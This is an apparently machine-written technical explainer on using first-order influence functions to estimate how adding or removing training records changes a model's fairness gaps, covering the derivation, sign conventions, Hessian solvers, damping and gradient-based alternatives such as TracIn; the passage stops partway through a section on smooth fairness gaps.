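# First-order influence functions for ranking training data by its effect on fairness

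## The effect of one training point on a fairness gap

An influence function is a formula from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more or less. Its main appeal is that it doesn't require refitting the model. Machine-learning researchers began using it in 2017 to trace predictions back to training data, and some have since applied it to fairness. If a lending model favours men over women, the formula scores each training record by how much it widens or narrows the gap. It can also score records that might be added, and sorting by score gives an order in which to add or remove data.

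### Training as minimising an average loss

Take a model that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. It starts from $n$ training points $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ holds a person's features, such as age and occupation, and the label $y_i$ is 1 for a high earner and 0 otherwise. The model has adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. A loss function $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts point $z$. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label: the loss is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 at 0.1. Training searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

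$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta).$$

This average is the training objective. Every point has weight $1/n$ in it, so adding a point, dropping one or counting one twice is equivalent to changing weights.

The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. At the minimum, the gradients of the individual training points sum to zero. Adding a point adds its gradient to the sum, so the minimum shifts to where the sum is zero again.

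The shift in a model's fitted parameters when one training point's weight changes is easiest to define if the training objective is strictly convex. A function is strictly convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph lies above the graph everywhere between them, so it has at most one minimum. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, has a strictly convex objective once it includes the usual penalty on large parameters. A neural network's objective is not guaranteed to be strictly convex, and two training runs on the same data can end at different parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which brought the method into machine learning, assumes strict convexity in its derivation.

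### Three fairness gaps

A fairness gap is the signed difference in some rate between two groups. Here $S=0$ denotes the protected group and $S=1$ the privileged group, $Y$ is the true outcome, and $\hat Y$ is the model's yes-or-no decision. In practice, the rates come from a validation set of held-out data with known labels and groups.

The demographic parity gap, also called the statistical parity gap, compares how often each group gets a positive prediction:

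$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S=0) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S=1).$$

If the model predicts a high income for 30 of 100 women and 47 of 100 men, the gap is −0.17, about the size of the disparity in the income-prediction example in *Selective Data Expansion for Model Performance* (Hasan and Pradhan, 2024). A negative gap means that the model disfavours the protected group. The aim is to bring the gap towards zero, whether it starts out positive or negative.

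The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among people whose true outcome is positive:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y=1, S=0) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y=1, S=1).$$

The *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) gives a small example in which the model correctly identifies 5 of 7 qualified women and 3 of 6 qualified men. With women as group 0, the gap is +0.214.

The predictive parity gap turns the condition round and asks how often a positive prediction is right:

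$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat Y=1, S=0) - P(Y = 1 \mid \hat Y=1, S=1).$$

If the model approves 50 women, 40 of whom qualify, and 100 men, 90 of whom qualify, the gap is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. *fairret* (2023), a framework for building fairness terms into training, lists these three criteria and several others, such as accuracy equality, which compares the share of correct predictions.

The choice of gap matters because the gaps conflict. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS marked black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity, meaning that its predictive value was equal for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*,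 showed that predictive parity forces unequal error rates when the groups' base rates differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

Similar arithmetic rules out closing all three gaps above at once. Within any group,

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1) = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1)\; P(\hat Y=1)}{P(Y=1)}.$$

A model that makes positive predictions for 40% of each group, with 60% of those predictions correct, satisfies both demographic parity and predictive parity. If the groups' base rates are 51% and 39%, the model identifies 47% of the actual positives in the first group and 62% in the second. A training point that reduces one gap may therefore widen another, so no score measures fairness in general.

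Much of the work on selecting data uses demographic parity, which has known weaknesses. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who proposed equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a model can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. They add that this can happen naturally when there is little training data for one group. A training point can therefore score well on this gap just by raising the disfavoured group's acceptance rate, whether or not the newly accepted people are qualified. Demographic parity also rules out the perfect predictor whenever the true outcome is correlated with the group.

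### The value of a point, and what it costs to measure

Adding data indiscriminately may not reduce a fairness gap, and group membership alone seems to be a crude guide to which records to add. In Hasan and Pradhan's example, the pool of records available to add underrepresents women, especially women with high incomes. Adding the whole pool, or a random fifth of it, did not change the disparity. Drawing equally from both groups helped modestly but reduced accuracy somewhat. Choosing records to balance the enlarged training set improved fairness by 65%, but accuracy fell sharply, by 6%.

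Data valuation gives each training point a number for its effect on a chosen quantity. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark for such methods, describes them all as mappings from data points to scalar scores. The quantity is usually accuracy or loss, but the definition allows others. *DIVINE* (Bhatt, Chien and colleagues, 2021) allows any function of the fitted parameters and uses a fairness measure as one case.

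Let $F(\theta)$ be the fairness gap of the model with parameters $\theta$. The obvious way to value a point is to train with it and without it, and compare:

$$\text{leave-one-out: } F(\hat\theta_{-z}) - F(\hat\theta), \qquad \text{add-one-in: } F(\hat\theta_{+z}) - F(\hat\theta).$$

Here $\hat\theta_{-z}$ comes from retraining without a training point $z$, and $\hat\theta_{+z}$ from retraining with a candidate $z$ from the pool. If adding one record moves the gap from −0.170 to −0.168, its retraining effect is +0.002, and the record helps because the gap is closer to zero. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) calls leave-one-out the "most direct and conceptually faithful approach" to valuation. Every estimate of a point's effect aims to approximate the retraining effect with less computation.

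The measured effect of one training point varies with the randomness of training and with how the data was prepared. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, stress that modern training is random, so two runs on identical data can differ by more than one point's effect. Estimating the effect with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ training runs, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many runs. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, deleted some entries from tabular datasets and filled them in by twelve different methods. The choice of method changed the leave-one-out values, even for records with nothing missing, and also changed how the records ranked.

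Computing time is the more pressing problem. Valuing all $n$ training points by leave-one-out takes $n+1$ trainings, and valuing a pool of $N$ candidates takes $N+1$. If the model trains in one minute, a pool of 10,000 records takes about a week. The runs are independent, so a large cluster could finish sooner. But the values hold only for the current model, and adding the best record slightly changes the effects of all the others. Picking $K$ records one at a time, and recomputing the values after each, takes roughly $N \times K$ trainings.

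Even that would not find the best set, because a set's effect need not equal the sum of its members' effects. Finding the best set by enumeration means training on every possible set, and there are $\binom{N}{K}$ sets of size $K$. For 10 records out of 1,000, that is about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets, which would take about eight million years at a billion trainings per second. Hasan and Pradhan note that subset selection is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Practical methods instead score points individually and combine the scores.

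### From robust statistics to fairness scores

Individual influence scores take little computation because everything they require is available from the model already trained. An influence score is the derivative of the chosen quantity with respect to the weight of one training point. Multiplying the score by $1/n$ gives an estimate of the effect of adding that point.

The idea is much older than its use in machine learning. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to see how robust the estimator is. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, also trace the idea to Jaeckel, who described it in 1972 as the infinitesimal jackknife. Regression analysts worried that a handful of odd cases could dominate a least-squares fit. Cook (1977),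 in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of each data point's contribution to the fit. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, discussed methods for single cases and for groups, and illustrated them with data from a Florida cloud-seeding experiment.

Nearly four decades later, Koh and Liang made the method usable on models with many parameters by approximating the computationally demanding second-derivative calculations. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, date the revival of interest within deep learning to Koh and Liang's paper, which estimated influence on the loss at a test point. Bhatt and colleagues replaced that loss with a group fairness measure, and Hasan and Pradhan used the resulting scores to choose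 new records from a pool.

### Why accuracy scores do not serve a fairness goal

Existing accuracy-based values may not identify the records that help fairness. Suppose a validation set holds 1,000 people, 50 of them from a minority group. Turning five wrong rejections in that group into correct acceptances raises accuracy by half a percentage point but raises the group's acceptance rate by ten points. A training record that causes those five changes would get an unremarkable value for accuracy and a very high one for demographic parity.

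Bhatt and colleagues built a toy case in which the most influential point depends on whether influence is scored by loss or by unfairness. They fitted a logistic regression to five points, four at the corners of a square and one further out, and it classified all of them correctly with no unfairness. Then they added a sixth point with a misleading label and group. The refitted model classified five of the six correctly, and its unfairness rose to 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, measured by adding the differences between the groups' true positive rates and true negative rates. The correctly classified outlier had the most influence when scored by loss, while the added point had the most when scored by unfairness.

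The six-point example shows only that such disagreement is possible. Naggita and LaChance tested real data, using values that measured each record's contribution to accuracy. They removed records from the German credit dataset according to these values and tracked the equalized odds difference, which compares the groups' true positive and false positive rates. Across the valuation methods and the ways of filling in missing data, removal typically did not improve this measure for either sex or age. With two of the methods, removing low-valued records also tended to reduce the share of women in the data. The systematic fairness check covers only one dataset, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere, but it agrees with the arithmetic above. Most valuation work still does not target fairness; *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*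 (2026) describes the field's central line of work as measuring value for accuracy or loss.

### Ranking, size and batches

People ask three different things of an influence score, and a score can be good for one and poor for another.

Ranking requires the least accuracy. Deciding which records to look at first takes only the right order, and an error that shrinks every score by the same factor doesn't change the order.

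Predicting the size of an effect requires more accuracy than ranking records by it. Suppose the gap is −0.17 and the score estimates the effect of each of the best records at +0.002, when the true effect is +0.004. The ranking may still be perfect, but if the effects add up, using 85 such records to close the gap would move it to +0.17, leaving the model equally unfair to the other group. Size also matters when deciding whether a gain in fairness justifies a loss in accuracy.

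The usual way to predict the effect of a batch is to add up the scores of its members, which ignores how they interact. The sum can be too large. Ten near-copies of one helpful record all receive high scores, although after the first few the rest may contribute little. The sum can also be too small. Koh and colleagues describe a cluster of training points where removing any one would barely change the model, because the others remain, but removing all of them would change it a great deal. When they removed large groups of points from the training data of logistic regression models, influence functions ranked the groups well, with rank correlations (where 1 means identical order) of 0.89 to 0.99 with the true effects on predictions and losses. However, the predicted sizes were often far off, and usually too small.

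## Estimating how a model's parameters change when a point is added

A training record can affect a fairness gap only by changing the fitted parameters, so the first step is to estimate that change. Retraining gives the exact change. The influence function approximates it using a derivative, the rate at which the parameters that minimize the training objective change as the record's weight increases.

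### The derivation

Write $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$ for the training objective and $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that minimise it. Now give some point $z$, from the training set or from outside it, an extra weight $\varepsilon$. The minimum moves to

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta), \qquad \hat\theta(0)=\hat\theta.$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small $\varepsilon$

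$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

The left side stays at zero as $\varepsilon$ varies, so its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is zero too. By the chain and product rules,

$$\nabla^2 R(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta(\varepsilon))\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = 0,$$

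where $\nabla^2$ stands for a matrix of second derivatives. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the last term drops out, and the matrix in the first term is the Hessian $H$ of the training objective. Solving for the derivative gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) derive the formula this way in *Better Hessians Matter*. Koh and Liang derive it by Taylor-expanding the same zero-gradient condition.

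The negative gradient is the direction in which the loss on $z$ falls fastest. The inverse Hessian stretches or shrinks its components according to how sharply the training objective curves. If the Hessian is diagonal, with 2 for one parameter and 0.1 for another, and the point's gradient is (1, 1), the derivative is (−0.5, −10). Moving the second parameter raises the loss on the other training points only slightly, so the new point shifts it twenty times as far as the first. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other points.

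In logistic regression, if the model gives a person with features $x$ a probability $q$ of high income, the gradient of that person's loss is $(q-y)x$ and the matrix of second derivatives is $q(1-q)xx^\top$. If the model already gives a high earner a probability of 0.99, the gradient is $-0.01x$, and adding that person hardly changes the parameters. If the probability were 0.1 instead, the gradient would be $-0.9x$, ninety times as large.

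### Adding, removing and the sign

Adding $z$ turns the average over $n$ points into an average over $n+1$:

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta) + L(z,\theta)\Big] = \frac{n}{n+1}\Big[R(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)\Big].$$

The factor in front doesn't move the minimum, so adding a point means setting $\varepsilon = 1/n$ exactly. The same algebra gives $\varepsilon = -1/n$ for removing a training point. The estimates are therefore

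$$\hat\theta_{+z}-\hat\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta), \qquad \hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta \approx +\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Most papers start from removing a point, but Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) start from adding one in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They note that the two are equivalent because a linear estimate is symmetric. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calls the influence of a point outside the training set "add-one-in" influence, and leaves that point out of the Hessian.

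If the objective includes a penalty on large parameters, Koh and Liang include it in $L$, so the new point's gradient contains the penalty's gradient. Omitting that gradient is equivalent to weakening the penalty slightly after each addition. The resulting error is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

We can check the estimate on a one-parameter model with the loss $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$, whose minimiser is the mean of the data. If four values have mean 10 and we add a fifth, 20, the Hessian is 1 and the new point's gradient is −10, so the estimated shift is 10/4 = 2.5. The true mean rises to 12, a shift of 2. With 100 original values instead of four, the estimated shift is 0.1 and the actual shift is 0.099.

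Papers differ on the sign of the formula. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, so a positive influence on a test loss means that adding the point raises the loss. Zhu and Cangelosi also treat a point with a positive score as harmful. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, define $\varepsilon$ as weight taken away, which removes the minus sign, so a positive score on a loss marks a helpful point. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, also drop the minus sign and mention the flip in a footnote. The scale varies too, because Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, sum the losses instead of averaging them, which makes the Hessian $n$ times larger and removes the factor $1/n$.

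Combining one paper's formula with another's selection rule can reverse a ranking if one describes adding a point and the other describes removing it. The records chosen to narrow a gap would then widen it. A point's effect on its own loss can be used to check which convention the code follows. The estimated effect of giving the point extra weight is proportional to $-\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, which can't be positive when $H$ is positive definite. If the code returns positive numbers here, its scores describe removal.

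### What the derivation assumes

The derivation differentiates a gradient, so the loss must have second derivatives. The hinge loss of a support vector machine, a linear classifier, has no second derivative at its kink. The loss equals $\max(0, 1-s)$, where $s$ is larger the more confidently correct the prediction is. It is straight on both sides of the kink at $s=1$, so the Hessian does not reflect how close a point is to the kink. Koh and Liang applied the formula to one trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and it considerably overestimated the effects of removing points. They then kept the trained weights but computed the influence scores with a slightly rounded hinge, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95.

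The Hessian must also be positive definite, which means that all its eigenvalues, the curvatures of the objective along a set of perpendicular directions, are above zero. The proof needs this so that the Hessian has an inverse and so that the implicit function theorem, which Grosse and colleagues invoke, guarantees a single smooth path of nearby minima to differentiate. Strict convexity alone is not enough. For example, $\theta^4$ is strictly convex, but its second derivative at the minimum is zero. An unpenalised logistic regression with more features than records has flat directions, along which the data don't determine the parameters. The usual squared penalty makes its Hessian positive definite by adding the same positive amount to every eigenvalue.

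The gradient at the starting parameters is zero if training has converged, but if training stops early, some gradient $g_0$ remains. Koh and Liang show that a Newton step (a jump to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation) then includes an extra shift of about $-H^{-1}g_0$, which is the same whichever point gains weight. So near a minimum, stopping a little early affects the predicted parameters more than it affects the ranking of the candidate points.

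Finally, the step must be small, because the derivative is exact only at $\varepsilon=0$ and the estimate extends it linearly to $\varepsilon=1/n$, holding the gradient and the Hessian fixed. This approximation causes all of the error in the example of the mean, which is 25% with four values and 1% with 100. Rubinstein and Hopkins analyse a Newton step that updates the Hessian for the changed data, which removes this error for quadratic losses. A penalised logistic regression trained to convergence satisfies the conditions on the loss, the Hessian and the minimum, but Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually don't.

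### One solve for the whole pool

By the chain rule, the estimated effect of adding $z$ on a quantity $F$ is the parameter shift multiplied by the gradient of $F$:

$$F(\hat\theta_{+z}) - F(\hat\theta) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla F(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The order of multiplication decides the cost. Working from the right means solving a system of equations for each candidate. Working from the left means solving once for

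$$s = H^{-1}\nabla F(\hat\theta),$$

which doesn't involve $z$. Because $H$ is symmetric, each candidate's influence score is then just $-s\cdot\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Grosse and colleagues count this ordering among the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining.

For a logistic regression with $p = 100$ parameters, $n = 30{,}000$ training records and a pool of 10,000 candidates, forming the Hessian takes about $np^2$ operations, or 300 million. Solving for $s$ takes about $p^3$, or a million, and scoring the pool takes a few million more. Training the model once, with 100 passes of gradient descent at about $2np$ operations each, takes 600 million. Estimating the effects of all 10,000 candidates therefore takes roughly half as much computation as training the model once, while computing the exact effects would take 10,000 trainings.

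Each new quantity requires solving for a new $s$. For example, scoring candidates for demographic parity, equal opportunity and validation loss requires solving for three values of $s$, but these calculations can share one factorisation of $H$. Like exact values, the scores need to be recomputed each time the model is retrained.

With large models, the gradients themselves take a lot of compute or storage. Wang and colleagues note that finding the most influential training points requires a backward pass over the entire dataset, since the search takes the dot product of $s$ with every point's gradient. *LoRIF* (2026) identifies storing or recomputing those gradients as a bottleneck that remains even when the curvature problem can be solved with little compute.

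### Solvers for larger models

A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries, which take up about four terabytes in single precision. Building it is unnecessary, because several methods can find $s$ using only products of the form $Hu$, where $u$ is a vector. The product $Hu$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $u$, and calculating it takes about as much computation as calculating a gradient.

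Conjugate gradient computes $H^{-1}v$, where $v = \nabla F(\hat\theta)$, by minimising $\frac12 t^\top H t - v^\top t$. This function has gradient $Ht - v$, so its minimum is at $t = H^{-1}v$. An exact answer takes $p$ iterations, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each iteration, however, requires a pass through all $n$ training points.

Koh and Liang therefore preferred a stochastic method, which later papers call LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-order Algorithm). It rests on a series for the inverse. For a single number $a$ between 0 and 2,

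$$\frac{1}{a} = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots,$$

so for $a = 0.5$ the partial sums run 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2. The matrix version is a recursion,

$$s_j = v + (I - \tilde H_j)\,s_{j-1}, \qquad s_0 = v,$$

where $\tilde H_j$ is an estimate of the Hessian from one random training point or a small batch. The loss must first be scaled down so that no eigenvalue is too large for the series to converge.

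The series converges slowest in directions of low curvature. For an eigenvalue of 0.001, the first 100 terms give less than a tenth of the correct value, while for an eigenvalue of 0.5, the first 20 terms are nearly exact. A new point also moves the parameters furthest in the low-curvature directions. Wang and colleagues found that these components are essential for good influence estimates, so stopping early can make the estimates much less accurate. Accurate estimates often take thousands of iterations.

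LiSSA has a reputation for being hard to tune. Klochkov and Liu (2024) showed in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* that its recursion is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic above, so its settings can be derived from the Hessian. The step size depends on the largest eigenvalue, and the smallest safe batch size depends on the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. Both can be estimated from matrix-vector products. With damping held fixed, they recommend from 150 steps for an image classifier with 11 million parameters to 2,000 for a language model with 7 billion.

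Estimating the Hessian from random batches adds noise. In *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024) chose representative training points instead. In an experiment on removing one class of images from a trained network, sampling by the model's predicted class probabilities matched the best result of random sampling with 900 points instead of 1,300.

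Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, avoids iteration by assuming that a neural network's curvature has a simple structure. It makes these simplifications:

- It replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters near their current values. For logistic regression the two matrices are identical.
- It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block per layer.
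- Within a layer, it treats the inputs as independent of the gradients at the outputs. The block then factors into two small matrices, and inverting those inverts the block.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has $10^{12}$ entries, while the two factors together have about two million. EK-FAC refines K-FAC by keeping the directions it finds and re-estimating the curvature along each. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It was about as accurate as traditional solvers, and the solve was orders of magnitude faster.

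An accurate solve seems worth the extra computation when one solve scores an entire pool. Hong and colleagues trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits and found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the error came from K-FAC's eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear gain from the same correction in small language models, but they worked with compressed and normalised gradients, which may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues started with EK-FAC and refined it with a few hundred LiSSA-like iterations. On a convolutional network, the rank correlation with retraining was 0.25 with EK-FAC alone, and 0.6 with the refinement and averaging over several trained models.

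An error in overall scale is less serious, because it changes the predicted size of each effect but not the order of the points. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2022), which removes training points to reduce unfairness, approximates the Hessian up to a constant factor and picks the factor that gives the best fairness score on the validation set.

### Damping

Damping adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to the Hessian, so the solver inverts $H + \lambda I$ and every eigenvalue rises by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the inverse falls from 1,000 to 91 along a direction of curvature 0.001, but only from 1 to 0.99 along a direction of curvature 1. Damping therefore makes a nearly singular system solvable by shrinking the estimated parameter changes in the directions that the data constrain least. It acts like a penalty on moving away from the current parameters, so the scores differ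 slightly from those of the original objective.

A neural network's Hessian may have negative eigenvalues, and Klochkov and Liu warn that these are not necessarily small. A modest $\lambda$ may therefore leave some of them negative. The Gauss-Newton matrix, by contrast, has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the network's outputs (*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, 2022), so any positive $\lambda$ makes it invertible.

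### Koh and Liang's test on logistic regression

Koh and Liang, who introduced the method to machine learning, tested it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a penalised logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images in ten classes. They picked a test image that the model misclassified and estimated each training image's effect on the loss for it. For each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects in either direction, they retrained the model without that image and compared the actual change in loss with the prediction. The two matched closely, and results were similar for other test images.

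That comparison used conjugate gradient run to an exact solution. LiSSA was also accurate when averaged over ten repeats of 5,000 iterations, although the total of 50,000 random draws was smaller than the number of training images. A single repeat was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

These conditions were favourable because the objective was convex, the penalty kept the Hessian well away from singular, and each removal changed the weights by only 1/55,000. The test also covered only the 500 images at the extremes of the ranking, where effects are easiest to measure, so it provides little evidence about the order of the thousands of points in between. It measured the effect of removals on a smooth loss, whereas choosing new data for fairness requires estimating the effect of additions on a gap between rates of yes-or-no decisions.

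### Replacing the inverse Hessian with a learning rate

A cheaper score skips the solve altogether. Instead of asking where the new minimum lies, take one step of gradient descent on the candidate alone. With learning rate $\eta$, the parameters move by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, and the quantity of interest changes by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla F(\hat\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This is the earlier formula with $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}$ replaced by the learning rate $\eta$. Since $\eta$ is the same for every candidate, only the dot product of the two gradients affects the ranking.

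In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced TracIn, which applies this idea throughout training instead of at its end. In the ideal version, each training step uses one point, and each point is credited with the fall in a test loss at every step that used it. These credits add up to the total fall in that loss. Replacing each fall with its linear approximation gives a sum of gradient dot products, each multiplied by the learning rate of its step. On a small digit classifier, the approximate changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes.

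Recording every step is impractical, and Hammoudeh and Lowd call the assumption of training on single points unrealistic. The practical version sums over a few saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_i).$$

A positive value means that $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$, which is the opposite of Koh and Liang's sign convention. Pruthi and colleagues argue that the score is also valid for a point outside the training set. For such a point, the score estimates the effect the point would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint, although the checkpoints came from training without it.

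Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) use only the final model in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* and apply the dot product of gradients to demographic parity, measured with predicted probabilities. They also point out that heavy damping makes the full influence score nearly proportional to this dot product, because $H+\lambda I$ is close to a multiple of the identity when $\lambda$ is large. In a logistic regression on 150 two-dimensional synthetic points, the dot product correlated almost perfectly with the full influence score for validation loss.

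When Koh and Liang dropped the inverse Hessian from the influence calculation for a logistic regression on 1s and 7s, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful and every other image appeared harmful. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either. Many of the training images that were actually harmful had the same label as the test image.

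The two results are compatible, because the dot product works when the objective curves about equally in all directions. With tabular data, it often doesn't. If a table lists capital gains in cents instead of dollars, that feature becomes 100 times larger, and so does its entry in both gradients. Its contribution to the dot product becomes 10,000 times larger, although an unpenalised logistic regression makes the same predictions. The inverse Hessian cancels the change of units. Standardising the features helps, but it doesn't remove correlations between them. For a model with a few hundred parameters, the exact solve takes so little compute that there is little reason to skip it.

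### Two senses of "first-order"

Zhu and Cangelosi call the influence function a first-order approximation, and Pruthi and colleagues use the same term for TracIn, but they mean different things. In statistics, "first-order" describes how the estimate depends on the weight of a point. Rubinstein and Hopkins define influence functions as a first-order Taylor series in the weights, so the estimated effect of a set of points is the sum of their individual effects. In optimisation, a first-order method uses only the gradients of the loss, not higher derivatives. A score that includes the inverse Hessian is therefore first-order in the weight but uses second derivatives of the loss, while the gradient dot product is first-order in both senses.

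## From a change in parameters to a change in loss or fairness

The chain-rule estimate $-\frac{1}{n}\,s\cdot\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, with $s = H^{-1}\nabla F(\hat\theta)$, works for any differentiable quantity $F$. Switching from loss to fairness requires replacing only $\nabla F$. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) does this for demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity in Gopher, a system that traces a model's bias to groups of training records.

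### Validation loss

Let the validation set hold $m$ points $v_j$, with features $x_j$, labels $y_j$ and predicted probabilities $q_j$. The average loss on them and its gradient are

$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(v_j,\theta), \qquad \nabla F(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla L(v_j,\hat\theta).$$

For logistic regression, each term in the gradient is $(q_j - y_j)x_j$. If a new point has features $x$, label $y$ and predicted probability $q$, the estimated effect of adding it is

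$$-\frac{1}{n}\,(q-y)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(q_j-y_j)\;x_j^\top H^{-1}x.$$

The estimate is an average over validation points, and confident mistakes dominate it because their weights, $q_j-y_j$, are the largest in size.

### Smooth gaps

A fairness gap counts yes-or-no decisions, and a small change in the parameters usually changes none of them. A smooth gap replaces each decision with the predicted probability. For demographic parity, let $V_0$ and $V_1$ be the two groups in the validation set, with $m_0$ and $m_1$ members:

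$$\tilde F_{\text{DP}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{m_0}\sum_{j\in V_0} q_j \;-\; \frac{1}{m_1}\sum_{j\in V_1} q_j.$$

In logistic regression, the gradient of $q_j$ is $q_j(1-q_j)x_j$, so

$$\nabla\tilde F_{\text{DP}} = \frac{1}{m_0}\sum_{j\in V_0} q_j(1-q_j)x_j \;-\; \frac{1}{m_1}\sum_{j\in V_1} q_j(1-q_j)x_j.$$

The smooth equal opportunity gap has the same form, except that both averages include only people whose true outcome is positive. It therefore needs outcome labels in the validation set, whereas the demographic parity gap needs only group membership. It also uses fewer people, so if the validation set has 50 people from the minority group and 10 of them have a positive outcome, that group's term in the gradient comes from those 10. Predictive parity conditions on the prediction, so its smooth version compares the ratio $\sum q_j y_j / \sum q_j$ between the groups, and its gradient follows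 from the quotient rule.

The factor $q_j(1-q_j)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. People with borderline predictions therefore count about 25 times as much as people with near-certain ones, which is reasonable because borderline decisions are the easiest to change.

Definitions of the smooth gap differ in ways that affect scores. Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, divide both sums by the size of the whole dataset instead of the size of each group. If 200 men and 100 women all have an output of 0.5, their version gives a gap of (100 − 50)/300, or 0.17, although the model treats everyone alike. They avoid this problem on their income dataset by resampling it to balance the groups. On unbalanced data, dividing each sum by the size of its own group avoids it.

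### The extra term on training data

When the validation set is fixed, a new training point can affect the gap only through the parameters. If the gap comes from the training data, the new point also joins one of the groups in the comparison. The derivative then has two parts:

$$\frac{dF}{d\varepsilon} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial F}{\partial\varepsilon}}_{\text{who is in the average}} + \underbrace{\nabla F^\top\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}}_{\text{how the model changes}}.$$

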